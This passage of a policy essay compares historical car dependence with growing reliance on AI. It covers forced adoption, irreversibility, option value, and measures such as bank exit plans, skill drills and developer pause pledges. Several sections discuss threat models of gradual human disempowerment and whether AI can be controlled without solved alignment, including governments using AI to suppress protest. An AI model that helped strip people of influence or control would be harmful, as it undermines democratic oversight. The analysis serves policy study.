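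Restrictions last longer when established companies profit from them. Large American meatpackers came to support federal inspection in 1906, provided that taxpayers paid for it, and the rules burdened their smaller competitors most. An AI licence that only the richest developers could afford might attract similar support, and those developers would then have a reason to defend it long after it had stopped serving its safety purpose.

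## Which mechanisms carry over from cars to AI

Repealing the Red Flag Acts was easy, but by the time American cities wanted fewer cars, most people's homes and jobs depended on driving. The table compares the mechanisms behind that dependence with what has happened in AI so far. Its last row covers pressure between users, which arises when one person's adoption of a technology leaves people without it worse off.

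| Mechanism | In the history of the car | In AI, compared with cars | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that assign resources | Street ordinances and parking minimums | Weaker | Few states have copied Montana's right-to-compute law |
| Earmarked money | Fuel taxes reserved for roads | Not yet visible | Companies and lenders pay for data centres, and can stop |
| Durable assets | Highways, houses and plots | Weaker | Servers last about six years, though power plants last decades |
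| Lost alternatives | Closed streetcar lines | Early signs, possibly stronger later | Less hiring of beginners, and mixed results on deskilling |
| Dependent industries | Carmakers that governments rescued | Stronger in finance, weaker in jobs | Heavy borrowing by the largest cloud companies, but few permanent jobs |
| Settled norms | Streets as places for cars | Not yet settled | Wide use of AI alongside strong local opposition to data centres |
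| Forced adoption | Heavier vehicles | Present, probably stronger | Faster software patching, and military rivalry |

### Rules, money and equipment

The law has helped AI less than it helped cars, since Montana's Right to Compute Act doesn't take space from anyone or require anyone to provide for AI.

The nearest equivalent to a parking minimum is an American military order. In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told every military department, combatant command and defence agency to name at least three AI projects within 30 days. Like the requirement for seven parking spaces per bowling lane, this minimum was set without regard to need. But a later secretary could withdraw the order in a day, while a car park built under a parking minimum remains after the council repeals the rule.

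Nothing in AI yet resembles the earmarked fuel tax. Corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That money came from companies and their backers, who can stop investing when they expect a poor return.

Servers wear out quickly, so the longest-lasting part of AI may be the software and procedures that organisations build around it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. An office could likewise keep a procedure designed around AI for decades while replacing the servers every six years, much as railways kept Stephenson's gauge after all his rails had been replaced. For now, procedures are less likely to become fixed in this way, because models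 change so often that users have to keep revising them.

### Alternatives, industries and norms

Cars and AI are most alike in the loss of alternatives. Occupations may be losing their future experts much as streetcar lines lost their riders, though the evidence so far is only suggestive.

With AI, the loss could also begin earlier. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to take over the work. Streetcar riders mostly left once they had another way to travel, but students can avoid a profession before AI can do the job. If AI then fails to meet expectations, the profession will still be short of people. The recent fall in computing enrolment fits this pattern, though it has other possible causes.

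Governments depended on carmakers largely for jobs, but they depend on AI more for growth and financial stability. We will learn how much this dependence would sway officials only if a large AI company gets into financial trouble like GM's.

Norms have changed less, though Narayanan and Kapoor notice some pressure on people who do without AI. New features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, and doing without AI has become "somewhat of an active choice". Yet most Montana voters would oppose a data centre nearby, and no insult for people who refuse to use AI has been as effective as "jaywalker" was against pedestrians.

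### How heavier cars put pressure on other drivers

In a crash, a heavier car protects its own occupants and endangers those in the car it hits. Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, measured the danger using police records from eight American states, which identified each vehicle so they could look up its weight. About 19 in every 10,000 collisions were fatal, according to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of a death in the struck car by 47 per cent.

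Anderson and Auffhammer found that crashes between two heavy cars of equal weight were no deadlier than crashes between two light ones, which is evidence against the idea that people who choose heavy cars drive more dangerously. The result also held when the researchers accounted for each vehicle's make and model, and when they predicted a vehicle's weight from the number of people in it.

In an article for Access Magazine, they add that extra weight makes a car's own occupants safer by about as much as it endangers everyone else. Suppose that adding 1,000 pounds to a driver's own car exactly cancels the danger from adding 1,000 pounds to the other car. The table shows how many collisions in 10,000 would then kill someone in the driver's car, assuming that 19 do when both cars are light.

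| | Other car is light | Other car is heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's car is light | 19 | 28 |
| Driver's car is heavy | 13 | 19 |

Switching to a heavy car lowers the driver's figure by 6 when other people drive light cars and by 9 when they drive heavy ones, so each heavy car bought gives the next buyer a stronger reason to switch. Once everyone has switched, the figure is back to 19, and they are all paying for more steel and fuel.

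In Arthur's model, earlier adopters make a technology better for the next user. People who buy heavy cars instead make it more dangerous for others not to have one. A technology can spread this way even if everyone would have been better off had nobody adopted it.

The law does little to correct this. Drivers could in principle pay for the extra danger through their insurance, but Anderson and Auffhammer found that 44 states required coverage of $25,000 or less for each person injured. That is far below the $5.8 million at which the federal government valued a life.

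"Forced" is a strong word for these purchases, since heavy vehicles also have more room and many people would buy them anyway. The race has also reversed before. The average weight of a new car or light truck fell from 4,060 pounds in 1975 to 3,228 in 1980, probably because of higher gasoline prices and new fuel economy standards, though it was back at its old level by 2005. Prices and standards affected the whole market, so drivers who moved to lighter cars did so along with many others.

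### The race to patch software

AI puts similar pressure on anyone who runs software. It helps both attackers and the people who repair software find security flaws quickly and cheaply. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) describes organisations racing to install patches that repair flaws before hackers can exploit them. In November 2026 Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

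A new patch can also leave those who have not yet installed it less safe than before its release. Google reports that attackers use language models to reverse-engineer patches and find the flaw each one repairs. One security executive told The Straits Times that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

Hurried patching can itself cause failures. AI recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some National Security Agency systems failed to restart after the patching that followed. Several other large outages that month are much weaker evidence of harm from hurried patching. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. Officials found no sign that the outages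 were linked.

Researchers know of real attacks on only 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026. Many of the patches for the other flaws could perhaps have waited, although prompt patching may have prevented further attacks. A bank cannot be sure which flaws attackers will choose.

A bank can keep up without using AI, as long as it can install patches that other companies write. Patching may not be enough for long. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, expects attackers to be able to exploit some flaws before any fix exists, and says small firms may need help getting access to the latest models. Defenders would then need AI because attackers have it, even if they would prefer that nobody had it.

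Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The computer scientist Justin Cappos told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official who now works for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks it helps defenders more. If she is right, this race could end better than the one toward heavier cars, because a good patch removes a flaw for everyone who installs it. Software would become safer overall, as long as programmers and their AI tools removed flaws faster than they added them.

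### Rivalry between states

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments will face the same pressure, because a state that relies on people for its defence may fall behind one that hands more of the work to AI. The Pentagon accepts this reasoning in its January memo, which calls the military's adoption of AI a race, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The memo concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

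The memo does not prove that a rival's progress forced the Pentagon to act, since officials who want AI for other reasons also have a motive to talk about rivals. But if both sides believe they are in a race, each will speed up and then see the other doing the same. Such a race would be harder to stop than the one in car weight, which Congress could slow by taxing every heavy vehicle in the United States, because no legislature has authority over the armed forces of two rival powers.

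Competition can also use up much of AI's benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that law and scientific research are so competitive that productivity gains lead to arms races with little value to society. If one side in a lawsuit uses AI to file three times as many documents, the other side may need AI just to read them.

### How fast AI is spreading

AI has spread much faster than the car did. In 1925, after roughly 30 years of car-making, the United States had about one car for every seven people. By May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, 62 per cent of Americans surveyed were using generative AI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026). The comparison exaggerates the difference, because trying a free chatbot is much easier than buying a car. But Stanford HAI found that generative AI also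 spread faster than the personal computer and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the number of people who can use a technology is a poor measure of how far they have reorganised their lives around it. *AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and the adaptation of people and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limits, which better models cannot remove. Society would therefore have many chances to shape AI as people put it to use.

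The 2026 figures mostly support them on how deeply people use AI. Only about a quarter of the AI users in the Stanford data, or roughly 15 per cent of everyone surveyed, used it every day. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a Census Bureau survey, found that 18 per cent of American firms were using AI around the end of 2025. These firms employed 32 per cent of workers, but 57 per cent of the firms using AI did so in no more than three parts of the business. In the Stanford data, firms in most of the seven countries surveyed even expected to use less generative AI in future.

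Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of senior managers which implies that 78 per cent of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. Allen thinks the gap comes mostly from whom each survey asks and whether it counts firms or people. Adoption can therefore look fast or slow depending on the survey.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggests that people's use of AI can deepen suddenly. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then began selecting the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Carmakers could not have changed how millions of people drove by altering a default setting.

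Slow adoption is also less reassuring than they suggest. Cars took decades to spread, and American cities lost most of their streetcars in that time. Slow adoption gives people time to intervene, but in the 1920s cities often intervened to help cars. Institutions that take a long time to adopt a technology may also take a long time to abandon it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also confident that people can control AI without first solving alignment. They think this is not especially hard, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. They also expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong about nearly everything. A government that relies on their view would be wise to have a plan in case it is wrong.

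### Leaving AI with AI's help

In some ways AI is easier to give up than the car. A company can withdraw a model from all its users on the same day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas nobody could have collected the 23 million cars Americans owned in 1930. Being able to change suppliers matters less, because a customer can switch and still use AI, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude.

Unlike a car, AI can do some of the work of replacing itself. A company that uses a language model to sort its invoices can have the model write an ordinary program that sorts them by fixed rules. The company can then stop using the model and keep the program, much as traders on Ethereum kept their own programs running during AI outages. AI could also write instructions for the tasks it has been doing and help train the people who will take them over.

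Suppose a company's programmers would need 1,000 working days to rebuild its AI-based systems as ordinary software. If AI can do 90 per cent of that work, the programmers need only 100 days, but the company has to rebuild the systems while it still has AI. If it loses access without warning, its programmers have to do the full 1,000 days of work, and there may be fewer of them than there once were.

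This alternative is also unavailable for much of the work that people give to language models. Companies often use a model because nobody can reduce the task to fixed rules. Without the model, they would need trained people, and even a good AI tutor could not produce an experienced doctor in a few months.

### Losing influence as well as skills

People who came to depend on cars still had their votes and still did work that others needed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both. They say economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what other firms sell, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

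If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that are funded by oil revenue and depend less on their people. A policy that cuts wages by a tenth costs a government about 8 per cent of its revenue if taxes on wages supply 80 per cent of that revenue, but only 2 per cent if they supply 20 per cent and taxes on AI profits supply most of the rest.

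Obvious remedies could make the problem worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the state for money while having less influence over it. People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

If a society lost much of its influence over its economy and government, the loss would be harder to reverse than car dependence, because people have used that same influence to cut car use, through protests in the Netherlands and a referendum in Stockholm. After such a loss, a society might want to change course but be unable to.

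The argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, workers' share of American national income had stayed at about 60 per cent for more than a century. To detect change, they propose tracking this share along with AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply addresses only part of the argument, because firms and governments may come to need people less even if people can control every AI system.

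### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that such gradual scenarios treat society as passive. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, above all organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than the loom-breakers were.

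Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. He thinks the European Union's labour protections may soften job losses, while China's government can keep tighter control over deployment, so he doubts that people everywhere would lose influence at the same time and permanently. Fear of advanced AI could even change how the technology develops before it arrives, a possibility he calls a "social singularity".

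The history of the car supports part of Jedlička's case, since protest helped change Dutch policy and stop some American freeways. But protesters have done best where the road was not yet built or where people had another way to travel. Jedlička accepts that the loom-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on AI and who defend it, much as suburban voters defend driving. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it may still fail.

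Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt, and think governments could use AI to predict protests and shut them down. Rivalry between states is another reason to doubt that countries will stay on different paths. A country that kept people in charge of more of its work could give others an example to copy, which Groningen's council did not have in 1977. But the country might abandon the attempt if its rivals gained a military lead.

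### When irreversibility is a harm

Few people regret that electricity is hard to give up, because it makes life better and countries can correct many of its harms while still using it. For example, they can replace a coal plant with wind turbines without anyone having to change their lamps. Only some of the harms of cars can be corrected this way. Refiners took the lead out of gasoline without anyone having to drive less, but shortening the distance from a suburban house to the shops requires rebuilding the suburb.

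As with cars, redesign can fix some of AI's harms but not others. A company can redesign biased recruitment software and keep using it. Irreversibility matters most for the harms that better software can't fix, such as a country running out of experienced specialists or its citizens losing influence over their government.

A lack of regret can be misleading, because people get used to what they have, as American pedestrians did to the new traffic rules. Choosing a technology while the alternative still works is better evidence that people want it. Households took up electric light when they could still buy oil lamps. Americans bought cars while the streetcars were running, but few ever chose parking minimums or streets they could not walk along. Most people can still do most of their work without AI, so their choices now are better evidence of what they want than choices made after the alternatives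 have gone.

Even a technology that turns out well can be risky to lock in early. Suppose a use of AI has an 80 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 10 a year and a 20 per cent chance of doing harm of 20 a year. On average it is worth 8 − 4 = 4 a year, so adopting it makes sense even if nobody can ever stop. If people can stop as soon as they discover the harm, they avoid the loss and the average rises to 8. The ability to stop therefore adds 4 a year, doubling the technology's average value.

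In four cases out of five, people would never use that ability, and might later decide it was a waste of money. Electricity now looks like one of those cases, but the first households to install it could not have been sure.

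## Ways to keep AI deployment reversible

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed a method for calculating the value of being able to change course. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* applies it to choices such as whether to build on wild land. Flooding a valley is permanent, but people who preserve it this year can still flood it next year. Anyone who compares only the average benefits of the two choices will therefore flood too many valleys. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to companies deciding when to build a factory.

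### What it is worth to be able to stop

Suppose a government can deploy an AI system now and gain 10. After that, the system is equally likely to bring another 20 or do harm of 30. If nobody can undo the deployment, it is worth 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 on average. If the government waits until it knows which outcome to expect, it gives up the first 10 but deploys only in the good case, so waiting is worth half of 20, or 10, on average. Waiting is better, even though deploying now would also have a net benefit on average.

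Now suppose the government can undo the deployment at a loss of c. In the bad case it loses c instead of 30, so deploying now is worth 20 − c/2. This beats waiting whenever c is below 20. People who want AI to spread quickly therefore have as much reason as cautious people to make deployment easy to undo.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two common measures of option value are equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that they differ. The first measure is the value of information to a government that has already decided to wait. In the example this is 10, because without the information the government would never deploy. The second is how much the option to wait adds to what the government could get by deploying at once, which is 5. A government that has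 not yet decided should use the second measure.

Option value can also be a minor part of a decision. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that option value mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary value correctly. Estimates of AI's harms are at least as rough as estimates of a forest's value, so an exact figure for the value of waiting would mean little.

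### Whether waiting teaches anything

Waiting helps only if the government learns something in the meantime. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that it does. In their model, evidence of harm emerges over time even if few industries use the technology, and some industries that have adopted it cannot stop using it. They suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harm learning. Under these assumptions, a society should adopt the technology gradually, but private companies will adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the harm.

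They also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. This depends on their assumption that the harm grows with the technology's abilities, which is more plausible for cyberattacks than for biased recruitment software.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. If so, a government that waits learns nothing about the harm. The table applies both assumptions to the example and adds a trial at a tenth of the scale.

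| Choice | Value if time reveals the harm | Value if only use reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully, with no way back | 5 | 5 |
| Deploy fully, with the option to undo it for 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Run a small trial, with no way back | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The trial does badly in the last column because it has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm. If nothing goes wrong during the trial, the government still can't be confident enough to expand the system. A trial that was certain to reveal the harm would be worth 9.5 in that column too.

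A trial's usefulness therefore depends on how quickly the harm appears. Stockholm's seven-month trial worked because traffic responded at once. A trial of the same length could show that an AI system gives bad advice, but probably not that a profession is losing its future experts. Making the deployment easy to undo is the best choice under both assumptions, so a government can work on that without first settling whether Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman are right.

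Companies have their own reasons to keep some options open. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, shows that when AI is improving quickly, a company may do better to run a pilot now and commit later, as long as what it learns is worth more than the pilot costs. A company that commits early gains more from later progress if it can swap models without rebuilding everything around them. This flexibility helps companies adopt better AI, but they have much less reason to pay for the ability to work without AI.

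### Exit plans for banks

European financial firms already have to plan for the loss of a technology supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Article 28 requires an exit strategy for every outside computing service that supports a critical function. The firm has to identify another supplier or a way to do the work in-house, plan how to move its data, and test the plan. Under Article 30, the contract must also oblige the supplier to keep the service running during the move.

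DORA also requires firms to keep a register of all their technology contracts. A similar register would have helped the Pentagon in 2026, when it had to ask its contractors how much they relied on Claude.

Most of the critical functions that banks had outsourced were still hard to move when the rules took effect. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks, and its *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) uses data from the end of 2023. Of the critical functions that banks had outsourced, 82 per cent were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95 per cent were also difficult or impossible to take back in-house. Both options were therefore difficult or impossible for about 78 per cent of outsourced critical functions.

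"Difficult" covers a wide range, and the figures for "impossible" are much lower. A year earlier, according to the ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024), banks could not replace the supplier in 5 per cent of critical outside contracts and could not bring the work back in-house in 20 per cent. Banks were therefore more often unable to resume the work themselves than to find another supplier.

It is too early to say how much DORA has helped. Tuominen (2026), a member of the ECB's supervisory board, says in *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks* that some banks are behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for disruption. Cloud services rose from about 4 per cent of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17 per cent in 2025. Tuominen also says that changes to IT systems caused 38 per cent of the major incidents banks reported in 2025. Changing suppliers is a large IT change, so a bank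 has good reason to avoid rehearsing it on live systems.

An exit plan could lapse in the same way. Staff can update the document every year without finding out whether the plan works. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) reports that speakers at an industry conference called for frequent drills that include senior managers. Drills take up staff time every year, and a bank that never loses a supplier sees little benefit from them.

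Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials expect AI developers to eventually qualify as critical suppliers, which regulators can inspect directly. Regulators have so far designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank that uses an AI model for a critical function has to plan how it would stop using the model, whether or not the developer has been designated.

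Exit plans mainly address supplier dependence, since a bank can comply by arranging to replace one AI model with another. Regulators could also require a plan for working without one. That would be much more expensive, because the bank would need to keep employing people who could do the work.

### Keeping skills in practice

Airlines have faced the problem of fading skills for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, after an analysis found an increase in manual flying errors. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hands-on control had held up fairly well despite little practice, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping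 track of the aircraft's position without the map display. Language models mostly take over mental tasks, so workers who use them may lose the kind of skills that faded most among the pilots.

The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in 1998, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It began teaching the subject again in 2015 out of concern that hackers could disrupt the satellite system. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, because its students needed it to pass the Coast Guard's licensing exam.

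A licensing exam can preserve a skill with little effort from the institution, since students do most of the work by studying. But examiners may drop the skill as out of date just as it becomes rare enough to need protection. The Navy's experience is also weak evidence about harder skills, because an officer can learn the basics of star navigation from a book, while nobody could rebuild a medical speciality that way.

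*The enrichment paradox* (2026) proposes that people do some of their work without AI, as a fire drill. In its mathematical model, when AI is very capable, a rule that people do 20 per cent of tasks without it (one day in a five-day week) preserves 92 per cent more human ability than no rule. The figure comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured the effect in a workplace.

The lost output is easier to estimate. In the earlier example, an office completes 100 reports a week with AI and 60 without. Working one day a week without AI reduces its output to 92. If this practice keeps its output without AI at 60 instead of letting it fall to 20, the office gains 40 reports in any week when AI is unavailable and loses eight in every other week. It breaks even only if AI is unavailable for one week in six.

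AI services are far more reliable than that, so an ordinary office would lose by practising this often. Practising one day a month would reduce output by only about two reports a week, but it might not be enough to keep the skill. Most employers will probably let such drills lapse, which will do little harm in many kinds of work. The case for compulsory practice, such as the fallback tests that Montana's legislature dropped, is strongest in hospitals and power stations, where even a short failure could kill people.

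### Human review and cash

Some laws preserve an alternative to automated decisions by giving people a right to it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. If a company is allowed to make such a decision because the customer consented or a contract requires it, the customer can ask for a person to step in and can contest the result. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Lenders therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

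The right to human review protects individuals better than it protects a society's ability to work without AI. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide 100,000 loan applications a year, 1 per cent of applicants ask for a review, and each review takes an hour. The reviews take 1,000 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job. If the AI failed, the one employee who does the reviews could not decide the other 99,000 applications.

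Companies can also weaken the right by giving reviewers too little time to disagree with the software, and governments can narrow it to help businesses. In 2025 Britain passed a law that allows more decisions to be fully automated, although people can still ask for human intervention.

Norway's protection of cash does more to keep a whole system working. Since October 2024, most Norwegian shops have had to accept cash from consumers. The government argued that cash would be no use in an emergency if nobody handled it at other times. Because the rule applies to everyday purchases, shops keep change in their tills and staff who know how to handle cash.

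When a law requires shops to accept cash, the shops bear the cost, and each cash payment costs more to handle as fewer customers pay that way. American streetcar companies had the same problem on lines with few passengers. Shopkeepers will have a growing reason to lobby for the law's repeal, while the people who would benefit from it in an emergency may not think about cash until one happens. A right to deal with a person instead of a chatbot could be lost in the same way.

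### Preparing for a loss of access

Kim and colleagues argue that individuals, societies and nations all need to prepare for AI lock-in, because disruptions to AI services or geopolitical conflicts could make its effects much worse. No individual can do all of this alone. A doctor can practise examining patients without AI, but cannot keep a training programme open. A medical association might keep the programme open, but could do little if a foreign government cut off the country's access to AI.

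The US export order that suspended Claude Fable 5 showed that this risk is real. A country could protect itself from a foreign supplier or government by keeping a downloadable model on computers it controls. It would have to pay for the machines and replace the model regularly, and finance ministers might stop paying if years passed without a crisis. Its people would also remain just as dependent on AI.

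### Permissions that expire

An expiry date makes a rule lapse by default. If a legislature permits a use of AI for five years, supporters have to win another vote to continue it. Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, by contrast, a government has to justify a restriction.

The highway taxes of 1956 show how an expiry date can fail. Congress scheduled them to end in 1972 but has extended them repeatedly. By 1972 states had built most of the interstate network, and millions of people relied on it. An expiry date therefore works best if it comes before people have reorganised their lives around what the law permits.

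Time-limited permission can also slow that reorganisation. A company that spends 100 on a system has to earn back 10 a year if its permission lasts ten years, but 20 a year if it lasts five. The company will invest less in anything that outlasts the permission, which lowers the cost of stopping but also rules out some useful projects. For data centres, a permission of about six years would end roughly when the owner had to replace the servers, so refusing to renew it would waste relatively little equipment.

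Renewal takes up legislators' time and lets companies plan their lobbying around a fixed date. It may also become a formality if nobody has collected evidence in the meantime. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring an independent evaluation before the vote, including an estimate of how well people could manage without the system.

### Developers' promises to stop

The measures described so far do little about competition between AI developers, which can make each of them release more powerful models sooner than it would like. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if it stopped while less careful rivals carried on.

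In November the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since customers could move to another developer. But a company has the most to lose from pausing when rivals are close behind, which is also when a promise to pause would matter most, so a promise it can withdraw at that point offers little protection.

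An agreement among developers could reduce this problem, much as fuel economy standards applied to all American carmakers at once. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

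One proposal was to measure progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that using it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

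These objections apply more to the measure than to the idea of agreed limits. Developers would have to pay for testing and give up some sales while they waited, and any developer outside the agreement could take those sales. A few companies might therefore keep to the limits only while no outsider was close to catching up. Governments could make the limits compulsory at home but would still face rivalry with other states.

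Limits on AI may also become harder to impose over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as people come to depend on AI, the immediate downsides of restraining it become more obvious, even if the risks of continuing are larger. It recommends letting people keep using existing systems while governments restrict the development of new ones. Hospitals and offices could then carry on as before, which would make a limit much easier to accept, but they would remain as dependent on those systems as before the limit.
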